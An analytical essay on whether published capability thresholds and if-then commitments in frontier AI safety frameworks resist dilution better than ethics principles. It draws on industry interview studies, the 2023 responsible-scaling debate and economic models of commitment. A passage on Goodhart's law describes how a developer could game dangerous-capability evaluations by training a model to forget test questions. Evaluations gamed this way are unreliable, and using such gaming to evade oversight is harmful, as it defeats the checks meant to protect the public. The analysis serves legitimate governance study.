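# Whether capability thresholds make AI safety commitments harder to dilute than ethics principles

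## What are ethics principles, capability thresholds and if-then commitments?

In the late 2010s, the promises AI companies published about limiting their own work were mostly lists of values, such as fairness and accountability. Since 2023, several of the largest developers have also published frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). In these frameworks, a company names dangerous abilities that a future model might have, describes how it will test for them, and promises particular protections if the tests find them. Supporters hoped these promises would be harder to evade than a list of values. Judging whether they were right requires a few terms, which companies and commentators do not always use in the same way.

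### The vocabulary

An ethics principle is a general statement of value that a company says guides its AI work. In one of its AI Principles of June 2018, for example, Google committed to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Google attached no measure of bias to the principle, no level at which bias becomes unacceptable, and no consequence for a product that reaches that level, so two engineers could both cite the principle and still disagree about whether a system complies.

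A prohibition is a categorical promise not to do a specific thing, regardless of any measurement. Google's 2018 document also included prohibitions, such as one on pursuing weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. A prohibition applies from the day the company makes it, and any dispute is about whether it covers a particular contract or product.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that should trigger a response from the developer when a model reaches it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

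Most capability thresholds are described in words, though people often speak of them as quantified. METR, a research group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, surveyed twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only xAI and the start-up Magic stand out there for relying heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear power, where risk managers use explicit numerical limits on risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the newest frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Companies usually bring in numbers after writing the threshold, when they decide which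 test results would suggest that a model fits the description.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do so that its developer can judge whether it is near or past a threshold. Anthropic, for example, ran "uplift trials" on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to measure how much it helped novices with weapons-related tasks. An ideal trial would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, tell them to build a real weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, often sets of questions that are easier than the real task. They reason that if a model fails the easier questions, it is unlikely to manage the real task.

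A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Some safeguards limit what users can do with the model, such as automated monitors that block dangerous requests and refer doubtful ones to human reviewers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse such requests.

An if-then commitment combines these elements. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." He added that the developer will delay deployment or development if the mitigations are not ready. This addition matters as much as the formula, because without it the developer has only announced a plan. In his example, the capability is coaching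 a malicious actor through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can meet neither condition should not even keep the model.

Karnofsky thought if-then commitments would appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year can sign because they believe strong protections will soon follow, while someone who never expects it can sign the same text because they believe the company will pay for little more than some tests. However, the commitment may not require those protections for years, and when it first does, the company has already paid for a powerful model and wants to sell it.

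### One commitment from start to finish

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a commitment on biological and chemical weapons that has all of these parts. It defines two levels of ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI does not define "meaningful", but "counterfactual" means beyond what the same person could have done with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not qualify. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new agent.

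OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. Domain experts wrote the biological tests, which follow five stages in making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available, because a capable attacker would try to obtain the same. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. For each automated test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance. Performance at that level suggests that the model may have reached High. These thresholds are numerical, but the framework does not include the figures. If the automated results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which may involve expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies or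 work by outside evaluators.

The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel makes the determination, which is the formal decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can find that the model has crossed, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. A test score above the indicative threshold is not enough to decide this, because the determination also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company's leadership appoints the panel's members. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including those on release, and can make them without the panel. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

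If the finding is High, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard, such as strict limits on who inside the company can access the weights. It also requires safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. Its examples are training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, checking customers' identities and banning offenders, but it warns that these are not a definitive checklist. Staff describe the planned measures and the evidence for them in a second report, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

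If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI does not deploy the model as proposed. It may continue developing the model, except at the Critical level, where missing safeguards also stop development. The advisory group can suggest a different form of release or better protections. An exception, known as a competitor clause, applies if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that it judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer.

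OpenAI promises much more here than Google does in its sentence about unfair bias. It commits itself to a test, a written record, a named decision-maker and a consequence. But the outcome depends on the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently", which are about as open to interpretation as "unfair".

### From principles to frameworks

Google and Microsoft published AI ethics principles in 2018. Public bodies followed in 2019. A group of experts convened by the European Commission issued guidelines for trustworthy AI in April, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its own principles in May. Critics complained that such statements were too vague to constrain anyone, and researchers later examined this by interviewing the staff who had to apply the principles.

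Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company borrowed the structure from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, which require stricter precautions at each level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. As the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, DeepMind at first named the dangerous capability levels and a menu of protections without specifying which protection went with which level, so it left much of the "then" in its if-then commitments for later.

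The same month, governments turned the practice of three companies into something closer to an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them, and in the extreme case the company would not develop or deploy the model. Signatories could define their thresholds by capability, but they could also use estimates of risk, or take account of safeguards and the setting in which people would use the model.

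According to METR, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had issued documents that METR did not count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still cited the figure of twelve in July 2026.

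METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve company frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. Some companies with a framework have therefore made no if-then commitment in Karnofsky's full sense. California legally requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Where a commitment can soften

A promise is diluted when it constrains less than it did. This can happen through quiet non-compliance, lenient interpretation, or changes that weaken the text. An if-then commitment has more parts than a principle, and it can be weakened at five points.

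The first is the choice of threshold. The company decides which dangers to cover and words the threshold itself, so it can set the threshold high or leave it vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against practice in established high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

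The next step is testing. A model that looks harmless may perform much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, so a half-hearted evaluation can place it below the threshold without anyone lying. Whoever then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold can interpret an ambiguous result as falling short. Outsiders are badly placed to object because, as Anterola and colleagues note, companies often rely on internal proprietary tests.

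A company can still weaken its response after admitting that its model has crossed a threshold. It may accept weak safeguards as sufficient or invoke a competitor clause. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied even to serious steps like pausing development. They also found promises to develop protections later instead of descriptions of those protections.

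Last, the company can revise the text. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. A revision does not necessarily dilute the policy. Companies drafted these documents before the abilities in question existed, so they probably got some things wrong. The Seoul signatories expressly kept the freedom to change their approach, on condition that they explain the changes publicly. But, as Stelling and colleagues note, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

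A principle has fewer weak points than the five in a threshold commitment only because it has fewer parts, so the number of weak points is not a case against thresholds. The comparison should rest on how well each kind of promise holds up under pressure. A commitment is harder to dilute if breaches are rarer, if they do the company more harm (through fines or the loss of reputation, staff or customers), or if other people can see them more easily. A commitment can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a company that openly rewrites its threshold every year is easy to catch but may not be much constrained. A vague principle can have no recorded breaches because nobody can say what would break it, so counting broken promises would favour the vaguest ones.

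## Why did ethics principles have so little force inside companies?

Critics usually blame the weakness of ethics principles on their vagueness. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites several scholars who warn that a company can publish an ethics statement instead of making itself accountable. If vagueness was the main cause, capability thresholds are a promising fix, because they give staff something definite to point to. But the people responsible for applying the principles also told researchers that they could rarely stop a product's launch, even when they could show that it had a problem.

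### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of whom had some formal responsibility for ethics. *Owning Ethics* calls these people "ethics owners" because, in corporate usage, the owner of a project answers for it across the whole organisation. The ethics owners struggled to say how their companies defined ethics or where in the hierarchy the job belonged, but they had no trouble saying that the companies rewarded revenue, launches and clicks. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, people discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual staff reviews.

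*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, the usual corporate name for this field. Eleven of them did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most of the 26 named the lack of adequate metrics as one of their biggest challenges. They mainly wanted measures of what their own work achieved, so that they could show managers its value and have it count towards credit and pay. Such measures would not show whether a product violates a principle, so the finding gives little support to the view that principles failed because nobody could measure them. Some interviewees also thought that inappropriate or misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none.

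The metrics companies did have often worked against ethics staff. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of them connected with responsible AI, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in the field. Interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle. But product teams had launch dates that leaders set with investors in mind, and careers depended on a "North Star" metric such as revenue or monthly users. Collecting better data or running a fairness evaluation took up time before the launch, and some teams assumed it would also make their model less accurate.

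One interviewee had been an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. He assessed whether the company should slow some things down on its platform to make its AI products more responsible. Anyone who wanted such a change had to show, with concrete evidence, that the company would lose more money by leaving things alone than by slowing them down. He never saw anyone produce that evidence while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before.

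When one interviewee recommended software for checking how a model performs for different groups, engineers sometimes asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no clear answer and no legal standard that would give him one.

Frequent reorganisations disrupted the progress ethics staff had made. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not get the information he needed to avoid repeating old projects. Reorganisations hurt ethics staff more than other employees because they had so little formal power. They depended on friendly engineers and sympathetic middle managers, who could be moved to other teams overnight. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

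### When the measurements existed

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people working on AI ethics at eight companies between February and July 2023. By then, some companies had formal ethics reviews before release and measurement tools that every team could use, so the study is a better test of what happens once measurements exist.

At one company, the ethics team built a fairness metric into the platform that engineers used for A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users. A member of the team told the researchers that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Another company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but an applied scientist who joined a high-priority product there three months before launch to help reduce its ethical problems summed up the instructions as "It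 doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Other launches followed the same pattern. One ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team saw the function as an exciting selling point, so they kept it and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Interviewees also said that people inside the company had known before a release about some of the problems that later dominated the news. In these cases staff had already found the problem, so better measurement would have added little.

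Many of the interviewees thought product managers should have the final say on how to weigh an ethical problem against a model's usefulness and cost. They saw their own role as providing information. One scientist complained that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought those teams should decide.

Ethics staff did win some arguments, and they did best when they could say the law required a change. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer saying so could override any amount of executive disagreement. Ethics staff also had unusual freedom during elections, public unrest and scandals, when companies feared for their reputations. Another interviewee said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it seriously hurt the product, unless there was a near-term legal risk.

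Later research found similar obstacles. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on about 22 hours of observation at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. It concludes that improving the tools was less urgent than addressing staff's disconnection from them and resistance to using them. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) covers harms such as stereotyping, which researchers have published many instruments to measure. Some practitioners said their organisations did not support their use of these instruments, or actively discouraged it, regardless of the instruments' quality.

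*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 reported that the available guidance and tools were too abstract to apply. At least 60 studies must therefore have reported both problems, which suggests that they often occur together. The counts cannot show which problem did more damage, because a study counts the same whether it discusses a problem at length or mentions it briefly.

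Deng and colleagues found that since 2023 companies have hired more specialists, adopted more standard tests and turned some voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists. Yet studies from 2024 and 2025 report that ethics work is short of staff and time, and that leaders push back when it would delay a launch. Companies seem to have found it easier to formalise the work than to accept delays because of it.

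### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between what an organisation announces and what it does or achieves. Ali and colleagues take two forms of it from a 2012 article by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. In the first, policy separates from practice. For example, a company announces that it will review every model for fairness, but its teams don't do the reviews. In the second, practice separates from purpose. The teams review every model as promised, but the reviews do little to make the models fairer.

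Metrics are a good remedy for the first kind. A manager can spot a missing required test result much more easily than a team's failure to "consider fairness". The metric in the A/B testing platform was even better here because it appeared in the engineers' normal workflow, so nobody had to remember to run it.

The second kind may get worse once a company commits to a number, because staff can meet the number and forget what it was for. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to justify calling a model fair. Measurement also takes time away from other work. Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had to spend their time looking for a metric of ethics, when they might have been introducing practices likely to help.

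Procedures can also reassure people who should be worried. Metcalf and colleagues warn that checklists and software packages may offer only "the illusion of completion". A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because the company reviewed its launches and had launch metrics, and ethical problems rarely surfaced. Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

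Bromley and Powell expected the second kind of decoupling to become more common. An organisation that ignores its own policy looks dishonest when outsiders demand transparency, so it has a reason to follow the policy visibly. But when the results are hard to measure, few people will notice if the policy achieves little. This describes AI ethics well, and it may describe frontier safety too. A company could run every capability evaluation in its framework and still release a dangerous model because the evaluations tested the wrong things. An auditor who checked only for compliance with the framework would find no problem.

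Explicit limits do not prevent this by themselves. Metcalf and colleagues draw on Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke up, killing its crew. Vaughan found that NASA engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly and had gradually come to treat repeated signs of danger as normal. Metcalf and colleagues point out that NASA at least had a clear idea of which losses were intolerable, while technology companies have no such boundary. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but the example should also worry supporters of thresholds, because NASA launched the shuttle despite having that boundary.

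### Vagueness or lack of authority?

These studies leave two explanations for why the principles were weak. Perhaps nobody could show that a company had broken one, or perhaps the people who could show it had no authority over launches.

The engineers' question about whether the threshold was 80% or 85% supports the first explanation. So does some interviewees' wish for regulators to set standards because they could not settle questions of fairness on their own. One social scientist who had worked at two large companies said it was hard to argue that a team needed to do something specific when neither the law nor the research was clear. The influence of lawyers also fits this explanation, since a lawyer can point to a definite requirement.

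The second explanation has stronger support because it accounts for the cases in which the evidence existed and the company went ahead anyway, such as the ignored fairness metric and the problems that staff knew about before release. It is much harder to find cases in these studies where someone had the power to stop a launch and held back only because the principle was unclear. Practitioners often asked for this power. Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop at a machine learning conference where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could improve. Several recommended a veto that nobody could overrule for other reasons, available to people at many levels, from individual employees to board members.

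However, this evidence comes mostly from people whose job was to raise concerns, and they may be inclined to think that their concerns were sound and that managers ignored them. The sample may be unusual in other ways too, since Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements. Product leaders might disagree with the ethics staff. The ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that many of these leaders saw the harms as hypothetical. Leaders with that view would say that nobody had proved the harms were real, and a clear threshold might have changed their minds.

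The two explanations overlap, because a rule can give authority to the people who apply it. A definite legal requirement strengthens a company's lawyers, provided someone outside the company will punish a breach. Vague rules can have a similar effect. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that broad and ambiguous privacy rules gave companies' privacy professionals more power, because companies relied on their judgement. Ari Waldman, whose work Ahlawat and colleagues discuss, was less hopeful about these professionals, arguing that vague procedural rules let companies' lawyers and consultants decide what the law meant, in ways that protected their employers. On either account, a vague rule favours whoever interprets it, and under most ethics principles the people who wanted to launch the product had the final say.

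Suppose a company adopts capability thresholds but the same executives still make release decisions. If ethics principles had little force mainly because staff couldn't prove a violation, the company should now delay or alter some models it would otherwise have released on time, because staff who object can point to a test result and a published promise. If the main problem was that staff lacked authority, the company will test its models and record which ones cross a threshold, then release them on schedule with whatever safeguards are ready. Staff may also feel pressure to judge an ambiguous result to be below the threshold, since the company then needs no new safeguards.

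Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that companies count how often an update that pushes a metric past its threshold is still approved, which could help to tell these outcomes apart. For frontier models, the relevant cases would be models that crossed a threshold and were released with safeguards below the company's own standard. The count would still miss a company that avoided crossings by testing badly.

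Frontier safety frameworks still largely leave the final decision to senior executives, as at OpenAI and Amazon. According to Stelling and colleagues, Amazon's team that tests for dangerous capabilities reports any threshold crossing to senior leaders, who approve the safeguards and make the "go/no-go decision". Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon a score of 10% for having designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk. Executives do now receive a report when their model crosses a capability threshold they published themselves, which most fairness teams could not arrange.

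*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which is whether anyone inside an organisation can stop a system rather than just recommend that someone else stop it. Its model is the final check before a rocket launch, when the person at each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon gives that power to the people who run its evaluations.

The experience of fairness teams may not predict what will happen to frontier safety teams. A company that fears a catastrophe may listen to its safety staff more carefully than a social media company listens to people who worry about bias. Deng and colleagues found few studies of responsible-AI work on generative systems and call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may be different. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that outsiders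 know far less about how developers decide to use a new model internally than about how they decide to release one.

### Harms that nobody has learned to measure

A principle's one clear advantage over a threshold is that it can apply to a harm nobody foresaw. An employee who notices such a harm can call it unfair and cite the company's own words. A threshold covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of and found a way to test for. Metcalf and colleagues worry that companies will turn ethics into a set of procedures too soon, closing questions about human values that should stay open.

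Something similar happened to several teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied. When companies shifted these teams towards legal compliance, members complained that other concerns, such as whether users could understand and control the systems, lost resources. Harms to small groups also got low priority because product teams judged projects by how many people they affected. One engineer wanted to promote local community content to help people take part in civic life, but the product team resisted because such a small amount of content would not move its main metrics.

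Some ethical decisions also have to be made before there is a model to test. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) reports that some participants dealt with ethical concerns by choosing not to link certain records, or not to collect photographs at all. Several people told Ali and colleagues about products for which the right answer was to leave AI out. A general commitment to privacy or fairness at least gives someone a reason to raise these decisions at the start.

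The right to raise a concern has little effect if nobody has to act on it. Companies often neglected the harms that were hardest to measure, even though their principles were broad enough to cover them. Thresholds would not have helped with these harms either. A frontier safety framework can require safeguards for a model that helps people build weapons, but a model that stereotypes its users may never come near any of the framework's thresholds.

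## Why might a threshold be harder to dilute than a principle?

A fairness metric did little for ethics staff who had no say over launches. One reason people expected a capability threshold to do better is that it comes with a promise made in advance. A week after Anthropic released its policy in September 2023, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended such policies as a way to move from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". Within weeks, critics replied that the commitments were not specific enough.

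### The dispute of 2023

METR, then called ARC Evals, argued that a company adopting such a policy must decide which dangerous abilities its current protections could not handle. It can then work out which tests to run first and which protections to improve. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the company kept its promises, and it warned against rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

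METR credits much of the design to Paul Christiano. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that a vague promise to improve safety later was not enough. He praised Anthropic for naming test results that would oblige it to move to its next level of protection, and he saw a well over 90% chance that the results would trigger that move before an irreversible catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, argued that people who wanted a pause in AI development should press for these policies to include conditions for stopping and resuming, because companies and governments could act on a concrete request.

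Simeon Campos, who had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, objected in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) that the thresholds left companies too much "wiggle room". Anthropic, for example, had written that a model at its third safety level was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world on its own. Campos noted that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a model did so anyway, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to meet a calculated core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years.

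Campos had the same complaint about METR's sample threshold for biological weapons. A model would reach it by making most people with any life sciences degree about as effective at developing a weapon as specialists with doctorates. He asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them, and thought no one could answer without a stated level of acceptable risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and also recommended that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

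The sharpest disagreement was about competitor clauses. METR feared that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones went ahead. It therefore suggested that a company could continue development if it believed its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Campos called this a "white knight clause" and argued that it makes the commitment meaningless, since every company thinks it is one of the good ones.

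The two sides were closer on regulation than their tone suggests. *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, a copy of METR's original post, called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward". METR dropped that phrase after readers complained, and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Christiano also wanted regulation. A commenter on Campos's post objected that nobody in the dispute thought the existing policies were enough, and that the real disagreement was over whether adopting them would make stronger rules easier to pass later.

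Campos wanted better thresholds and did not object to thresholds in general. He thought better ones would make commitments falsifiable and stop companies from changing the criteria later.

### Rules, standards and who judges

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a similar contrast with driving, where a legislator can set a limit of 70 miles per hour or tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what "reasonable" means and judges have to work it out. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can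 easily find out what it requires.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how precise a command is from whether its content is set in advance. A command set in advance can be crude, and a judge can apply a very detailed analysis after the event. By this distinction, an if-then commitment is usually a mixture of rules and standards. OpenAI's indicative test scores work like a rule, because the company sets them in advance. Its words "meaningful" and "sufficiently" work like standards, and so does Google's sentence about unfair bias.

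Under an ordinary legal standard, a court with no stake in the result decides what was reasonable, but a company judging its own model has already spent money on it. Outsiders should therefore value whatever the company settles before it knows which answer will be expensive. They can also apply a rule themselves, without waiting for the company to interpret it, if they can see the test results.

### A promise that becomes expensive

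Deciding something early helps only if the company sticks to the decision. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it was best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker who is free to choose the best action at each moment can do worse than one bound by a rule, even if they mean well and know exactly what each policy will do. Until then, Fischer wrote in a 1988 paper on monetary policy, discretion had seemed to have a decisive advantage, because a policymaker with a free hand could always choose whatever the rule would have required. But people act today partly on what they expect the policymaker to do later. When the time comes to act, a policymaker with discretion treats those earlier decisions as fixed, and so ignores how expectations of the later policy shaped them.

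In their two-period case, x₁ is what people do in the first period and π₂ is the policy in the second. The best overall plan includes ∂x₁/∂π₂, the effect of the later policy on the earlier behaviour. A policymaker who decides afresh in the second period leaves this term out. The two plans are the same only if the term is zero or if changes in x₁ do not affect welfare.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built. Once houses are there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government pays for the dams and levees. If they had known the government would refuse, they would have lived somewhere else.

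If product teams at an AI company expect executives to waive missing safeguards when a launch is due, they will put off work on the safeguards. The executives will then have a finished model, no protections and the prospect of an expensive delay, so a waiver may look like the best choice left. If the teams expect the executives to hold the model back, they have a reason to start early, and the delay may never be needed. The Carnegie Endowment primer offers some evidence of this effect. It says Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for models at its next level. This is the company's own account, though, and it might have hired many of those people anyway.

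The effect depends on whether people believe the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment in 2026. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, as long as the other side can see that they are gone. A company that publishes a policy gives up very few options, because the board that approved it can approve a different one.

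Schelling's idea of a focal point is more encouraging. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not confer, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. People can coordinate without talking if one answer stands out. Employees, journalists and officials who might object to a release also need to coordinate, since an objection is much more effective when others join in. They may each draw the line in a different place if the company has promised only to be fair, but a published threshold gives them a common line. Christiano hoped for something like this when he wrote that transparency about these policies creates "a focal point for debate and for pressure to improve". A phrase like "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is probably a weaker focal point than a number would be.

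### Gaps in the text and in the tests

No company can write down in advance what it will do about every ability a future model might have. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and Oliver Hart and others have studied who gets to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. In a voluntary framework, the company normally decides, so it can release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody listed. Adding that ability to the next version of the framework closes one gap, but a longer list makes it easier to argue that anything missing was left out on purpose.

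The tests can also become unreliable. In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. A test of laboratory knowledge may be a good guide to whether a model can help someone build a weapon as long as nobody has a reason to change the score, but the developer has a reason once a high score means months of delay. It could run the test as promised after training the model to forget the facts in the questions, while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge of biology intact.

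Schuett and colleagues mention the best-known case of such gaming, Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. Something similar can happen without fraud if managers question a test's design only when its results suggest danger, because the company will gradually collect tests with reassuring results. A principle has no score to manipulate, but this did not help the ethics staff whose companies went ahead anyway.

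### When precise rules come too early

A precise threshold is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Schuett and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should write highly specific rules for frontier developers only when they understand the risks and know what behaviour would reduce them. In 2024, capability thresholds met neither condition. The risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, there were no best practices for testing dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards were adequate for which capabilities. Schuett and colleagues thought the law could require developers to have a policy and describe its main components, but should leave the specific thresholds and tests open for the time being.

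The newsletter Transformer similarly argued that companies will ignore if-then commitments under competitive pressure unless somebody enforces them, but that it was premature to write particular commitments into law.

American nuclear regulation shows that specific requirements can fall short even in a field with more settled science than AI. According to Schuett and colleagues, regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants but moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

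These arguments are about what regulators should write, and they apply less strongly to a threshold that a company writes for itself. Schuett and colleagues think that companies have most of the expertise, and information that nobody else can see, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. They are unsure what follows from this. A company might abuse the freedom that a principle gives it, or it might comply with a rule only superficially and exploit the loopholes. They recommend principles with close supervision, perhaps by regulators who work permanently in the developers' offices. The ethics principles of 2018 had no such supervision, so their weakness is poor evidence against principles that someone outside the company enforces.

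A company that sets a threshold prematurely may also put it in the wrong place. It then has a good reason to move it, and after a few justified revisions, an unjustified one will attract less notice.

### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows how these considerations interact. The numbers are imaginary and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose that a company would lose C by keeping a commitment, mostly through delay. It complies as long as C is less than it would lose by either of two alternatives. It could break the commitment quietly, with an expected loss of pL, where p is the chance that outsiders recognise the breach and L is the loss if they do. Or it could rewrite the commitment openly and lose R through criticism and reduced trust. Let L be 100 and R be 30.

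People rarely agree that a company has broken a vague principle, so let p be 0.1. A quiet breach then costs 10, and the company complies only while C is below 10. A breach of a threshold is much easier to recognise, so let p be 0.7. A quiet breach now costs 70, but the company can rewrite the text for 30 instead, so it complies only while C is below 30. That limit is three times as high as the principle's, although p is seven times as high. Once p reaches 0.3, making the threshold clearer has no further effect unless rewriting also becomes more expensive.

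The company can also run the tests and leniently determine that the model has not crossed the threshold. Let q be the chance that outsiders recognise the leniency. q is probably well below p, because the company holds the data and can point to a real process. If q is 0.15 and the loss is again 100, the expected loss from a lenient determination is 15, so the threshold holds only up to 15. In general, the limit is the smallest of pL, qL and R.

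| Commitment | Quiet breach | Lenient determination | Open rewriting | Holds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 10 | included in quiet breach | 30 | 10 |
| Threshold, no room for leniency | 70 | not available | 30 | 30 |
| Threshold, company judges its own results (q = 0.15) | 70 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Threshold, outsiders check the results (q = 0.5) | 70 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

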